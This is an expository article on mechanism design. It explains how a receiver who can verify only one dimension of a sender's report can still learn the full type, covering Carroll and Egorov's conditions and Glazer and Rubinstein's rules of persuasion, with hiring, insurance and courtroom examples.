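# Carroll and Egorov on Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification

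## The question, the model and the two-skill example

Strategic communication is the branch of economic theory about what a receiver (she) can learn from a better-informed sender (he) who wants to make a good impression. If she can check nothing, his words are cheap talk, and a sender who always wants to look better has no reason to be honest. A receiver who can check everything does not need his words. In many real exchanges, she can check some things but not others. An employer has time to test a few skills, a prosecutor can corroborate some of a defendant's statements, and an insurer inspects part of a claim.

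In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019), Carroll and Egorov ask when a receiver can learn every part of a sender's information if she can check only one part. The answer depends on how the sender's reward combines the parts. For a wide class of rewards, one check is enough if the receiver chooses which part to check at random, with the right probabilities. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein published the closest earlier model in 2004. Their receiver makes only a yes-or-no decision, and they did not consider full learning.

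### One test for two skills

An IT firm is hiring a programmer and cares about math skill x and coding skill y. The candidate knows both numbers. The firm knows only that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The candidate wants the firm to think that x + y is as high as possible, perhaps because his salary depends on it. The firm can give him one test, which reveals one of the two skills exactly.

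Suppose x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, so the true sum is 0.8. If the firm decides in advance to test math, it learns that x = 0.6 but nothing about his coding skill, y. Its best guess for y is the average, 0.5, so it estimates the sum at 1.1. If it had decided to test coding instead, it would have estimated the sum at 0.7.

The firm does better if it lets the candidate choose the test. He picks his stronger subject, so if he requests the math test, the firm can infer that y is smaller than x. If he then scores 0.6, the firm considers y equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, so it estimates y at 0.3 and the sum at 0.9. Its estimate of the sum is always 3/2 of the tested score, so the candidate does prefer to be tested in his stronger subject. The math test gives him an estimate of 0.9, while the coding test would give him 0.3. However, the firm still learns only that the untested skill is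 somewhere between 0 and the tested score.

The third procedure closes that gap. The firm asks the candidate to name p = x/(x + y), the share of math in his total skill, and then gives him the math test with probability p and the coding test with probability 1 − p. An honest candidate names 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If he takes the math test, he scores 0.6, and the firm infers that y = 0.2 because math makes up three quarters of the total. If he takes the coding test, he scores 0.2, and the firm uses the same ratio to infer that x = 0.6. Either way, the firm learns both skills and their sum, 0.8.

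Now let him lie and name 0.5. The firm thinks his two skills are equal. If it tests math, it sees 0.6 and concludes that the sum is 1.2; if it tests coding, it sees 0.2 and concludes that the sum is 0.4. Each happens half the time, so on average he makes an impression of 0.8, the same as before. This is no accident of the numbers. After a claim of p̂ the firm reads a math score of x as a sum of x/p̂, and a coding score of y as a sum of y/(1 − p̂). The average is

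p̂ · x/p̂ + (1 − p̂) · y/(1 − p̂) = x + y.

A claim that makes one score look more impressive also makes that test less likely, and the two effects cancel.

Some lies leave the candidate worse off. If he names 1, he takes the math test for certain, and the firm puts the sum of his skills at 0.6 because it thinks he cannot code at all. If he names 0.9 and draws the coding test, his score of 0.2 would imply a math skill of 1.8 on a scale that stops at 1, so the firm knows he lied. But he is indifferent between the truth and a lie such as 0.5. The claim that the firm learns everything therefore depends on a standard assumption in mechanism design (the theory of how to set up rules so that self-interested people reveal what they know), which is that the designer can choose which equilibrium the parties play when the rules allow several. The rules here also allow an equilibrium in which every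 candidate names 0.5 whatever his skills, the firm thinks the worst of anyone who names something else, and it learns only the skill it tests.

Risk aversion strengthens the candidate's incentive to be honest. The truth gives him 0.8 for certain, while the lie gives him a gamble between 1.2 and 0.4. If his satisfaction is the square root of the impression he makes, honesty is worth about 0.89 to him and the lie about 0.86 on average. Carroll and Egorov prove more generally that a rule under which the receiver learns everything from honest reports still works if the reward is transformed by any increasing function with diminishing returns. With increasing returns, the rule can fail. If the candidate's reward were the square of the impression, honesty would bring him 0.64 and the lie an average of 0.80, so he would prefer to lie.

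### The model

The sender's private information is his type, a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) of nonnegative numbers. Each entry is a dimension, such as one skill or one item in an insurance claim. The entries have no upper limit. The receiver starts with a probability distribution over types and ends with a belief about the sender's type, which may still be uncertain.

The payoff function V gives the sender's reward for each belief the receiver might end up with. V(a) is his reward if she is sure that his type is a. The reward could be a salary, or the probability that a prosecutor drops the case. V never falls when any dimension of the type rises, and V(0) = 0, where 0 is the type with zero in every dimension. Setting V(0) to zero loses no generality, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the sender's incentives. When he faces a random check, he maximises his expected reward.

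The receiver first commits to a rule that sets the probability of checking each dimension after each message. The sender then sends a message, and the receiver draws one dimension according to her rule and sees its true value. She forms her belief, and the sender collects his reward. A mechanism consists of the messages allowed, what each type says, the checking probabilities after each message, and the beliefs that follow. It is valid if no type gains by sending a different message and if the receiver's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. It achieves full learning if the receiver always ends up certain of the sender's whole type.

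The receiver chooses what to check but cannot set rewards. Carroll and Egorov have in mind an interviewer who must write her supervisor a truthful report, but who cannot offer the candidate a bonus for candour or dock his pay. In much of mechanism design, the designer sets the payments too. Carroll and Egorov acknowledge that the limit of exactly one check is more artificial, but adopt it because it gives the starkest result. Letting the receiver sometimes check nothing would not help her, since she could check any dimension in those cases instead without making lies more attractive.

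One might expect an easier task if the receiver cares only about the total. A firm may want to know what the candidate is worth and have no interest in how his worth divides between math and coding. Carroll and Egorov show that the task is no easier: under a mild condition on V, whenever some mechanism lets the receiver learn V(a), another lets her learn a itself. (The condition is that if she is sure the reward for his true type would be c, but unsure of the type, he gets c.)

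Bayes' rule determines the receiver's beliefs after anything that can happen in equilibrium, but it does not determine them when a check contradicts the message, because that never happens in equilibrium. For those cases Carroll and Egorov use punishment beliefs, under which the receiver treats a sender caught lying as the worst type, 0. No other beliefs deter lying better. Taken literally, though, they are strange, because a firm that sees a candidate score 0.2 in coding after he claimed 0.6 must conclude that he has no skill at all, even in coding.

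The assumption can be read in more natural ways. The receiver may have a tiny doubt about the test itself. Or she may be able to give a proven liar the worst reward, as when a company refuses to hire a candidate who lied, or an insurer need not pay any of a claim once it has shown one item to be false. Or she may be able to ask only whether a dimension equals a particular value, so that a "no" leaves 0 possible. An earlier draft of *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2017) instead used a basic model in which the receiver had to believe the value she had just checked, a rule they call trusted verification, and included the harsher punishment only as a variant.

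### Why honest reports are enough

A mechanism can use any messages, including a ranking of one's skills, a coded phrase, or a probability, as in the hiring example. Lemma 0 in the published paper is a revelation principle: if any valid mechanism achieves full learning, then so does a valid direct mechanism with punishment beliefs, in which the sender truthfully reports his whole type. To show that full learning is impossible for some V, it is therefore enough to rule out direct mechanisms of this kind.

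The proof builds the direct mechanism from the original one. When the sender reports â, the receiver checks each dimension with the average probability that type â would have faced under the original rules. If the check agrees with the report, she believes the report; if not, she believes 0. An honest sender of type a gets V(a), as he did before. If he reports â instead, he gets V(â) when the receiver checks a dimension where a and â agree, and zero otherwise. Under the original rules, he could have imitated type â by sending the messages that â sends. A check on a dimension where the two types agree would have left the receiver certain that she faced â, so he would have got V(â) there too, and he would have got at least zero on the other dimensions. Lying in the new mechanism therefore gives him no more than imitating â did in the original one, which was at most V(a) because the original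 mechanism was in equilibrium.

Everything now comes down to the checking probabilities. Write pᵢ(â) for the probability of checking dimension i after the report â. Full learning is possible if and only if one can choose these probabilities so that, for every true type a and every report â,

V(a) ≥ V(â) × (the sum of pᵢ(â) over all dimensions i where âᵢ = aᵢ).

The left side of the constraint is the payoff from reporting honestly. The right side is the reward for being the person described in the report, multiplied by the probability that the check lands on a true part of it. A check always exposes a report that is false in every dimension, so the dangerous lies mix truth with exaggeration. The constraint includes neither the distribution of types nor the rewards for uncertain beliefs.

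Under direct reporting, the firm can still test each skill with probability equal to its share of the reported total. If the candidate with skills (0.6, 0.2) reports (0.6, 0.6), he faces each test with probability one half. He gets 1.2 if the firm tests math, which confirms his report, and 0 if it tests coding, which reveals the lie. Previously, he got 0.4 when the firm tested coding. His average is now 0.6, less than the 0.8 he gets for telling the truth. So the indifference between lying and telling the truth is gone, at least for a candidate with some of each skill. The receiver's power to choose the equilibrium still matters, because the beliefs that make honesty the better choice are part of the equilibrium.

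### Rewards that add up

The hiring example extends to any number of dimensions as long as the reward is additively separable, meaning that V(a) = v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ), a sum of separate terms with one for each dimension. Each vᵢ is increasing and starts from vᵢ(0) = 0. Proposition 1 states that the receiver then achieves full learning if she checks dimension i with probability

pᵢ(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ)/V(a),

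the share of the total reward that comes from that dimension. (If V(a) is zero she may check whatever she likes, since nobody would lie in order to get nothing.) The proposition adds that no other probabilities work.

These probabilities deter lying. After a report of â, dimension i is checked with probability vᵢ(âᵢ)/V(â), and the reward for passing the check is V(â). Their product is vᵢ(âᵢ), so a liar's expected reward is the sum of vᵢ(âᵢ) over the dimensions he reports truthfully. Since âᵢ = aᵢ on those dimensions, this sum cannot exceed V(a), the reward for an honest report.

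Suppose a policyholder has lost three items worth $500, $300 and $200, and the insurer pays whatever total it believes. The insurer can inspect only one item, and chooses the first, second or third with probability 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2. If the policyholder inflates the first item to $1,500, the claim doubles to $2,000, but the insurer now inspects that item with probability 0.75. He gets $2,000 one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of $500, when he would have got $1,000 by being honest. A different policyholder, who lost only the first two items and invents the third, escapes detection four times in five and averages $800, the same as he would have got by telling the truth.

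This second policyholder is the key to why the probabilities are unique. Take any type a, and let a′ be the type that agrees with a except that dimension i is zero. If a′ passes himself off as a, only a check on dimension i can expose him, so he expects at least (1 − pᵢ)V(a). To deter him, V(a′) must be at least that large. Rearranging gives

pᵢ ≥ (V(a) − V(a′))/V(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ)/V(a).

The same argument sets a minimum probability of checking each dimension. With additive rewards, these minimums sum to exactly 1. The probabilities also sum to 1, so each must equal its minimum. In the hiring example, a candidate with math skill 0.6 and no coding skill will pose as (0.6, 0.2) unless the firm tests coding at least a quarter of the time. A candidate with coding skill 0.2 and no math skill will do the same unless the firm tests math at least three quarters of the time. The firm can deter both only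 by testing coding exactly a quarter of the time and math exactly three quarters. The argument also applies to indirect mechanisms, in which the sender sends something other than his type, so more elaborate messages would not loosen the constraint.

When each vᵢ is continuous and strictly increasing, as Carroll and Egorov assume here, the sender need not report his type. He can instead name the checking probabilities q₁, …, qₙ himself, as in the hiring example. If the receiver then checks dimension i and sees the value s, she infers that vⱼ(aⱼ) = (qⱼ/qᵢ) · vᵢ(s) for every other dimension j, and from that recovers each aⱼ.

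She also needs to know only V, not how types are distributed, so a mistaken view of the distribution does no harm. The simpler procedure, in which the candidate picks his own test, does depend on the distribution. The firm's estimate of 3/2 of the score was right only because skills were uniformly distributed.

Commitment is also unnecessary. After hearing the message, the receiver expects to end up certain of the same type whichever dimension she checks, so she is indifferent between the checks and willing to follow the prescribed probabilities. This assumes that checking is free. If a check had even a small cost and she could skip it, a receiver who had heard a full report that she believed was honest would have no reason to pay for one. A receiver who had heard only probabilities would still want the check, because the ratios alone don't tell her the overall level.

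The last property requires every vᵢ to be linear. The sender and receiver then don't have to agree on the scale of measurement, so long as the sender names probabilities. Suppose a candidate's skills are 0.6 and 0.2, but he overrates both by half and thinks they are 0.9 and 0.3. He still names a probability of 0.75, and the firm still infers his true skills. If the firm asked for the skills themselves, he would fail either test and appear to be lying. The other properties also hold for many non-additive rewards, including many submodular ones, in which the dimensions partly substitute for one another.

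## The exact condition for learning everything from one check

An additive reward is a borderline case, because only one set of checking probabilities deters every lie. If the dimensions partly substitute for one another, more than one set usually works. If they are strict complements, none does.

### Two dimensions

Suppose the sender's type is a = (9, 16). Write a|1 for the type (9, 0), which keeps only the first dimension of a, and a|2 for the type (0, 16), which keeps only the second. Proposition 3 in Carroll and Egorov states that with two dimensions, full learning is possible if and only if, for every type a,

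V(a) ≤ V(a|1) + V(a|2).

In other words, a person with both strengths must be worth no more than two people who have one strength each.

Suppose the sender gets V(a) = √(a₁ + a₂) when the receiver believes his type is a, and she checks the first dimension with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂ = 1 − p₁. A sender of type (9, 0) gets 3 if he is honest. If he claims to be (9, 16), he gets 5 when she checks the first dimension and nothing when she checks the second, so she deters him if 5p₁ ≤ 3, or p₁ ≤ 0.6. A sender of type (0, 16) gets 4 if he is honest, and she deters him from making the same claim if 5p₂ ≤ 4, or p₁ ≥ 0.2. Any p₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore deters both lies.

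For a general V, the same two constraints are p₁V(a) ≤ V(a|1) and p₂V(a) ≤ V(a|2). Adding them gives the condition in the proposition, since p₁ + p₂ = 1. Conversely, if the condition holds, the receiver can set p₁ = V(a|1)/V(a), which is 0.6 in the example, and p₂ = 1 − p₁.

The receiver doesn't have to worry about other liars. A sender of type (9, 7) could also claim to be (9, 16), and would get 5 only if she checked the first dimension. But he would give up an honest reward of 4, while the sender of type (9, 0) would give up only 3, so checking probabilities that deter type (9, 0) also deter type (9, 7).

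If V(a) = max(a₁, a₂), the receiver can check whichever dimension the sender reports as higher. The sender can't exaggerate that one without getting caught, and he has nothing to gain by lying about the other. If V(a) = min(a₁, a₂), the receiver can't deter false claims to be (1, 1). A sender of type (1, 0) gets nothing if he is honest, so he will make this claim unless she is certain to check the second dimension. A sender of type (0, 1) will make it unless she is certain to check the first. She can't do both because she can check only one dimension. The same problem arises if V(a) is the product a₁a₂.

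Carroll and Egorov explain the contrast with a hiring example. A candidate strong in one skill is tempted to claim to be strong in both, and the firm can deter him by testing his weak skill often enough. But the firm has only one test to deter both candidates weak in math and candidates weak in coding. If the skills are substitutes, a second strength adds little to the reward, so a moderate chance of exposure is enough to deter each type. If they are complements, a second strength adds so much that the required probabilities of testing each skill sum to more than 1, which is impossible with one test.

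### More than two dimensions

With n dimensions, a liar can mix truth and exaggeration in many more ways. For any set S of dimensions, write a|S for the type that agrees with a on the dimensions in S and is zero on the rest. Suppose a sender makes a report a that is true on exactly the dimensions in S. The receiver believes him if she checks one of those dimensions, so his expected reward from lying depends only on S. Among such senders, type a|S has the lowest reward for honesty, because all his other dimensions are zero. If she deters him, she therefore deters every other sender whose report is true on exactly those dimensions.

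This leaves a finite list of constraints for each report a, one for every set S:

(the sum of pᵢ(a) over the dimensions i in S) × V(a) ≤ V(a|S).

Now let rᵢ = pᵢ(a)V(a). Because the probabilities add up to 1, r₁, …, rₙ add up to V(a). The receiver must therefore split V(a) into nonnegative shares, one for each dimension, so that the shares for any set S of dimensions add up to no more than V(a|S). She can solve this problem separately for each report.

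Suppose a job involves three skills, and the salary depends only on how many of them the candidate has. One skill is worth 4, two are worth 5 and three are worth 7. If a candidate claims all three, the firm can split the 7 equally, which means testing each skill with probability 1/3. A candidate with two skills who claims all three gets 7 two times in three, for an average of 4.67, which is less than the 5 he would get by being honest. A candidate with one skill who claims all three averages 2.33 instead of 4. If a candidate claims two skills, the firm tests each of those with probability 1/2, and if he claims only one, it tests that one, so no candidate gains by lying.

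Now lower the salary for two skills to 4. Splitting the 7 equally no longer works, since a candidate with two skills would rather have an average of 4.67 than a certain 4. Unequal splits don't help either. The shares would have to satisfy

r₁ + r₂ ≤ 4, r₁ + r₃ ≤ 4, r₂ + r₃ ≤ 4.

Each share appears twice, so adding the three inequalities gives 2 × 7 ≤ 12, which is false. Whatever probabilities the firm uses, it tests at least one of the skills no more than a third of the time, and a candidate who lacks only that skill will claim to have it.

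When the reward depends only on the number of positive dimensions, full learning is possible exactly when the reward per positive dimension never rises as that number increases. In the first example, it falls from 4 to 2.5 to 2.33. In the second, it falls from 4 to 2 and then rises to 2.33.

### The general condition and its proof

The argument against the values 4, 4 and 7 combined the constraints for the three pairs of skills. If each pair has a weight of one half, the total weight on each skill is 1, and the combined constraint is 7 ≤ ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6. Proposition 2 states that every failure of full learning has a proof of this kind. Give each set S a nonnegative weight λ_S, such that for each dimension, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. Full learning is possible if and only if every type a and every such choice of weights satisfy

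V(a) ≤ the sum of λ_S V(a|S) over all sets S.

With two dimensions, the only possible weights are some λ on each dimension alone and 1 − λ on the pair, so the condition reduces to the one in Proposition 3.

The condition is necessary. If full learning is possible, suitable shares exist for every a. We can multiply the constraint for each set S by λ_S and add the results. Each share rᵢ then appears on the left with a total weight of 1, so the left side is V(a). The right side is the weighted sum in the proposition.

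The other direction, that the shares exist if the condition holds, uses linear-programming duality, the principle that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. Suppose that for some a with V(a) > 0 there is no suitable way to split V(a). Duality then gives nonnegative weights for which the weighted sum of the V(a|S) is less than V(a) and each dimension has a total weight of at least 1. The condition in the proposition requires a total of exactly 1. If dimension i has a total above 1, we can move some weight from a set that contains i to the same set without i. This leaves the totals for the other dimensions unchanged, and it can't raise the weighted sum because V never rises when a dimension falls to zero. Repeating this step brings every total down to exactly 1 while the weighted sum stays below V(a), which violates the condition.

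The receiver then checks dimension i with probability rᵢ/V(a). Suppose a sender of true type b reports a, and the report is true only on the dimensions in S. His expected payoff is the sum of the shares rᵢ over S, which is at most V(a|S). Because a and b agree on S, V(a|S) equals V(b|S), which is at most V(b), the payoff he would get by reporting honestly.

### The same problem as sharing a cost

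Splitting V(a) in this way is mathematically the same as a cost-sharing problem. When several people share the cost of a service that any group of them could buy separately, a division of the total cost is in the core if no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. If the people are the dimensions, the total cost is V(a), and the cost of serving group S is V(a|S), then the divisions in the core are exactly the shares that the receiver needs.

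The core can be empty. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020/21) give an example in which three people need tickets, and each ticket costs 1 euro and covers up to two people. The three must pay 2 euros in total, but no pair will pay more than 1. Adding the constraints for the three pairs shows that twice the total is at most 3 euros, but it must be 4. The values 4, 4 and 7 fail in the same way.

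Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition in the 1960s; Shapley's version appeared in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced. A cost-sharing game is balanced if the total cost never exceeds a weighted sum of group costs when the weights of the groups containing each person add up to 1. Proposition 2 has the same form, with one cost-sharing game for each type a, and the constraints that keep senders from lying correspond to those that keep groups from leaving.

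### Substitutes

A payoff function is submodular if a gain in one dimension is worth no more when the others are higher. The square root of a sum and the maximum are both submodular. For these functions, Proposition 4 gives an explicit recipe. The receiver starts from the type 0 and fills in the reported dimensions one at a time, in a fixed order. The probability of checking each dimension is the increase in the reward from filling it in, divided by V(a).

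Suppose V is the square root of the sum and the sender reports (9, 16, 11). Filling in the dimensions from left to right raises the reward from 0 to 3, 5 and then 6. These increases are 3, 2 and 1, so the receiver checks the dimensions with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the true type is (9, 16, 0), the lie succeeds five times in six and the sender gets an average of 5, the same as from honesty. If the true type is (0, 16, 11), the lie succeeds only half the time and the sender gets an average of 3, compared with roughly 5.2 from honesty.

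The recipe works because a liar's expected reward is the sum of the steps for the dimensions he reports truthfully. The receiver calculated those steps with his false claims already filled in. Without those claims, each step would be at least as large, by submodularity, and the steps would add up to V(a|S), which is no more than his reward for honesty.

Different orders can give different probabilities. With V = √(a₁ + a₂) and a report of (9, 16), filling in the first dimension first gives p₁ = 3/5, while filling in the second first gives p₁ = 1/5. These are the two ends of the range found earlier. The receiver can also average over all the orders, which here gives p₁ = 2/5. In the corresponding cost-sharing game, this average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total according to what each participant adds. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) showed that for convex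 games, in which participants add more to larger groups, the value is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points. The result also applies to cost-sharing with submodular costs, because reversing the sign of the costs gives a convex game.

Submodularity is sufficient for full learning, but it isn't necessary. If one, two and three skills are worth 4, 5 and 7, the values are not submodular, because a second skill adds 1 and a third adds 2. The recipe also fails for these values. The firm would test the three skills with probabilities 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, and a candidate who lacked only the second skill would get 6 on average by claiming it, but only 5 by being honest. Testing each skill with probability 1/3 deters him.

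### Complements

A payoff function is supermodular if a gain in one dimension is worth at least as much when the others are higher. It is strictly supermodular if the gain is worth more. Proposition 5 gives a simple test for when full learning is impossible: it fails if there is any type a for which

V(a) > V(a|1) + … + V(a|n).

To see why, consider the n types that each keep just one dimension of a. A sender who has only dimension i gets pᵢV(a) on average by claiming to be a. These averages add up to V(a), which is more than the sum of the types' honest rewards, so at least one type gains by lying. If V is strictly supermodular, this inequality holds at every type with all dimensions positive, so full learning is impossible.

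The test covers only lies by senders with a single positive dimension, so a payoff function can pass it even when one check isn't enough to learn everything. The values 4, 4 and 7 pass easily, since three separate skills are worth 12 in total, but a candidate with two skills can't be trusted.

### How much depends on the punishment

The exact condition depends on how badly a liar fares when the receiver catches him. Carroll and Egorov's 2017 draft gives a complete answer for any number of dimensions only in the variant with severe punishment. Under trusted verification, a liar may keep some of his reward, because the receiver must still believe the value she has checked.

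This can rule out probabilities that otherwise work. Take V = √(a₁ + a₂) again, and suppose the receiver answers a report of (9, 16) by checking the first dimension with probability 0.6. A sender of true type (9, 7) gets 4 if he is honest. If he claims (9, 16) and she checks the first dimension, she sees the 9 he reported and he gets 5. If she checks the second, she sees the 7, and the worst she can believe is that he is (0, 7), which still gives him √7, or about 2.65. His average from lying is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.65 = 4.06, so he lies. If the probability were 0.4 instead, he would get less from this lie than from honesty.

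Carroll and Egorov prove that submodular payoffs still allow full learning under trusted verification, although they have no similarly simple recipe for the probabilities. Strictly supermodular payoffs still rule out full learning. For payoffs in between, Carroll and Egorov have an exact condition only for two dimensions. It is stricter than the one in Proposition 3, so some payoff functions that allow full learning with punishment beliefs don't allow it under trusted verification.

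### What the receiver can learn when the condition fails

Full learning requires the receiver to learn every possible type, so a violation at a single type prevents it. She may still be able to learn most types. Carroll and Egorov showed in their 2018 working paper that she can fully separate an arbitrarily large set of types if V is close enough to submodular, but they caution that this may not be the best use of her check.

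Suppose a firm is hiring for two skills, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the candidate's payoff is

V(a) = (1 − t)(a₁ + a₂) + t · min(a₁, a₂),

where t lies between 0 and 1. The larger t is, the more the skills complement each other. For any t above 0, the condition in Proposition 3 fails at every type with two positive skills. Yet the firm can still fully learn a share 1 − t of all types, or 80 percent if t = 0.2.

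The firm can do this by not learning the weaker skill of the most lopsided candidates. If a candidate's weaker skill is less than t times his stronger one, he asks for a test in his stronger subject and gets it. Everyone else reports both skills, and the firm tests each skill with probability equal to that skill's share of the reported total. A lopsided candidate who scores x on his test could have any skill from 0 to tx in the other subject. If the firm pays him the average value of V over those possibilities, he gets (1 − t/2)x.

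Suppose t = 0.2 and a candidate has a math skill of 0.5 and no coding skill. If the firm knew his type, it would pay him 0.4. If he claimed to have 0.5 in both skills, the firm would test each with equal probability, and he would get 0.9 half the time, or 0.45 on average. He would therefore lie if the alternative were full disclosure. But if he asks for the math test, the firm can't distinguish him from candidates who have up to 0.1 in coding, so it pays him 0.45 and he no longer gains by lying.

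The same holds for other claims. The smaller of two skills is at most their average, so V(a) is at most (1 − t/2)(a₁ + a₂). A candidate whose report is true only about a skill of x therefore averages at most (1 − t/2)x. A lopsided candidate can get that much by asking for a test of his stronger skill. A balanced candidate gets at least the value of his stronger skill by being honest, so lying doesn't help him either. In the square of possible types, the lopsided candidates occupy two triangles, each with area t/2. The firm fully learns the skills of the remaining candidates, who make up a share of 1 − t.

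As t approaches 1, this share falls to zero. When t = 1, the reward is min(a₁, a₂), and every candidate with unequal skills asks for the test in his stronger subject. The firm learns that skill exactly and estimates the other at half the score. The firm can still learn both skills when they are equal, by testing each with probability 1/2.

If a firm uses V = min, treats the two subjects alike and fully learns every candidate with equal skills, it can't fully learn any group of candidates with positive probability. In at least one subject, anyone with a skill of s could copy the candidate who has s in both and get s at least half the time. Because the rule treats the subjects alike, this is true in both, so every candidate must get at least half his stronger skill. Across all candidates, half the stronger skill averages 1/3. The weaker skill also averages 1/3, and the firm's estimates must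 match it on average, so nobody can get more than half his stronger skill, except perhaps a group of candidates with probability zero. A candidate whom the firm fully learns gets exactly his weaker skill. Outside that group, his weaker skill must therefore be exactly half his stronger one, and such candidates also have probability zero. This argument doesn't rule out learning a larger share with a rule that treats the subjects differently or doesn't fully learn every candidate with equal skills.

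## How the result relates to Glazer and Rubinstein's rules of persuasion

Carroll and Egorov's receiver wants to know everything about the sender. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a receiver (their "listener") who only has to say yes or no. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if his average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers. The worker knows how he did in both jobs and wants to be hired however he did.

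The sender's type is a pair of values (x₁, x₂). Some types are acceptable, and the set of acceptable types can have any shape. The receiver knows how likely each type is. She commits to a rule that specifies, for each message, which dimension she will check, possibly at random, and which values will lead her to accept. She may also decide without checking. The sender then picks the message that gives him the best chance of acceptance. The receiver makes a mistake if she accepts an unacceptable type or rejects an acceptable one, and she wants the rule with the lowest probability of a mistake.

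The receiver has little power to deter lies, because the worst she can do to a liar is reject him, and an unacceptable sender would expect to be rejected even if he told the truth.

### The L-principle

Take an acceptable type (i, j) and two unacceptable types that each share one value with it, (i, s) and (t, j). On a grid, they sit at the corner and the two ends of an L. Write μ for the probability that the receiver makes a mistake about a given type. The L-principle states that under any rule,

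μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

To prove it, let m be the message that type (i, j) sends. If the receiver rejects him after hearing m, she makes a mistake. If she accepts him without checking anything, she would also accept the unacceptable types (i, s) and (t, j) if they sent m. If she accepts him after checking the first dimension, she would also accept (i, s), who has the same value there. If she accepts him after checking the second dimension, she would also accept (t, j) for the same reason. So whatever her random draw, she either rejects (i, j) or would accept at least one of the unacceptable types. The probabilities of these three errors, rejecting (i, j), accepting (i, s) and accepting (t, j), therefore add up to at least 1. If the unacceptable types have better messages than m, their chances of being accepted can only be higher.

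### The best rule

The L-principle sets a lower limit on mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two dimensions and finitely many types, the receiver can always reach this limit. She solves a linear program, choosing a number μ(x) ≥ 0 for each type x to minimise the sum of p(x)μ(x), subject to the inequality above for every L. Here p(x) is the probability of type x.

The receiver can turn any solution into a rule. If the sender reports an acceptable type (i, j), she rejects him without checking with probability μ(i, j). Otherwise, she checks one dimension and accepts him if it matches his report. She checks the first dimension with probability no higher than the smallest μ(i, s) among the unacceptable types with the value i, and she limits checks of the second dimension in the same way. At a solution, she can choose checking probabilities within these limits that, together with the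 probability of rejection, add up to 1. An unacceptable sender can be accepted only if his report is true in one dimension and she checks that dimension, which happens with probability at most his μ.

Suppose a suspect's lawyer says that the two witnesses against his client contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Each witness's account takes the value 1, 2 or 3, all nine pairs are equally likely, and the judge should release the suspect only if the accounts differ. One account on its own tells her nothing about whether they do. The acceptable type (1, 2) forms an L with (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the types (1, 3) and (2, 3) form similar ones. Adding the three inequalities gives

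μ(1, 2) + μ(1, 3) + μ(2, 3) + 2[μ(1, 1) + μ(2, 2) + μ(3, 3)] ≥ 3.

The six mistake probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1.5, so the judge errs with probability at least 1.5/9, or 1/6. She can achieve this minimum by asking the lawyer for both accounts and tossing a coin to decide which to investigate. If the accounts match, he has to misstate one of them, and she fails to detect it half the time. Without a coin, her probability of error is at least 2/9.

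In the two-dimensional problem, the receiver never needs more randomness than a fair coin. A linear program of this kind always has a solution at a corner of the region defined by its constraints, and Noga Alon proved that each μ is 0, 1/2 or 1 at every corner. After an acceptable claim, the receiver either rejects, checks one dimension with certainty, tosses a coin to choose between the two checks, or tosses a coin to choose between one check and rejection. With additive rewards, by contrast, Carroll and Egorov's receiver has to check each dimension with a probability exactly equal to its share of the total reward, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

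The receiver doesn't need to commit to the rule either. Glazer and Rubinstein use the dual of the linear program to construct a strategy for the sender that makes the receiver willing to follow the rule. In the judge's case, the lawyer tells the truth if the accounts differ. If both accounts are 1, he claims (1, 2) or (1, 3) with equal probability, and he mixes in the same way if both are 2 or both are 3. When the judge hears (1, 3), the claim is true with probability 1/2, both accounts are 1 with probability 1/4, and both are 3 with probability 1/4. If she investigates the first witness and finds a 1, the claim is true with probability 2/3, so she releases the suspect. If she finds a 3, she knows the claim is false. Investigating the second witness is just as informative, so she is willing to choose between the witnesses by flipping a coin.

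With two dimensions, the best rule never has a mistake probability above 1/3. If a share δ of types is acceptable, the receiver can reject everyone and be wrong with probability δ. Or she can toss a coin to choose which dimension of an acceptable claim to check. Unacceptable types then get in at most half the time, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never above 1/3, and it equals 1/3 when δ = 1/3. The best rule can be wrong this often. If the judge should release the suspect only when the two accounts match, she can do no better than reject every request, and she is wrong a third of the time.

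### The same test with a hiring threshold

Glazer and Rubinstein also consider values drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, as in the example of the programmer with two skills. Suppose the firm should hire the candidate if and only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. If it ignores what he says, it can do no better than to test math and hire him if he scores at least 1/2. It then wrongly rejects one eighth of all candidates and wrongly hires another eighth, so it errs with probability 1/4.

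The firm can do better by letting the candidate choose which skill it tests and hiring him if he scores at least some threshold z. For z between 1/2 and 1, it wrongly rejects candidates whose skills are both below z but add up to at least 1, who occupy a triangle with area (2z − 1)²/2. It wrongly hires candidates who have one skill above z but too little of the other, who occupy two triangles with a total area of (1 − z)². The sum of these areas is smallest at z = 2/3, where each triangle has an area of 1/18 and the firm errs with probability 1/6. At this threshold, for example, it wrongly rejects a candidate with skills (0.6, 0.6) and wrongly hires one with (0.7, 0.1).

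No rule does better, even with random tests. If a candidate is acceptable and neither skill exceeds 2/3, lowering either skill by 1/3 makes him unacceptable, apart from borderline cases. He and the two lowered types therefore form an L. These L's fill three triangles, each with an area of 1/18, and by the L-principle they add at least 1/18 to the probability of a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more groups of the same size elsewhere in the square, which brings the minimum to 1/6.

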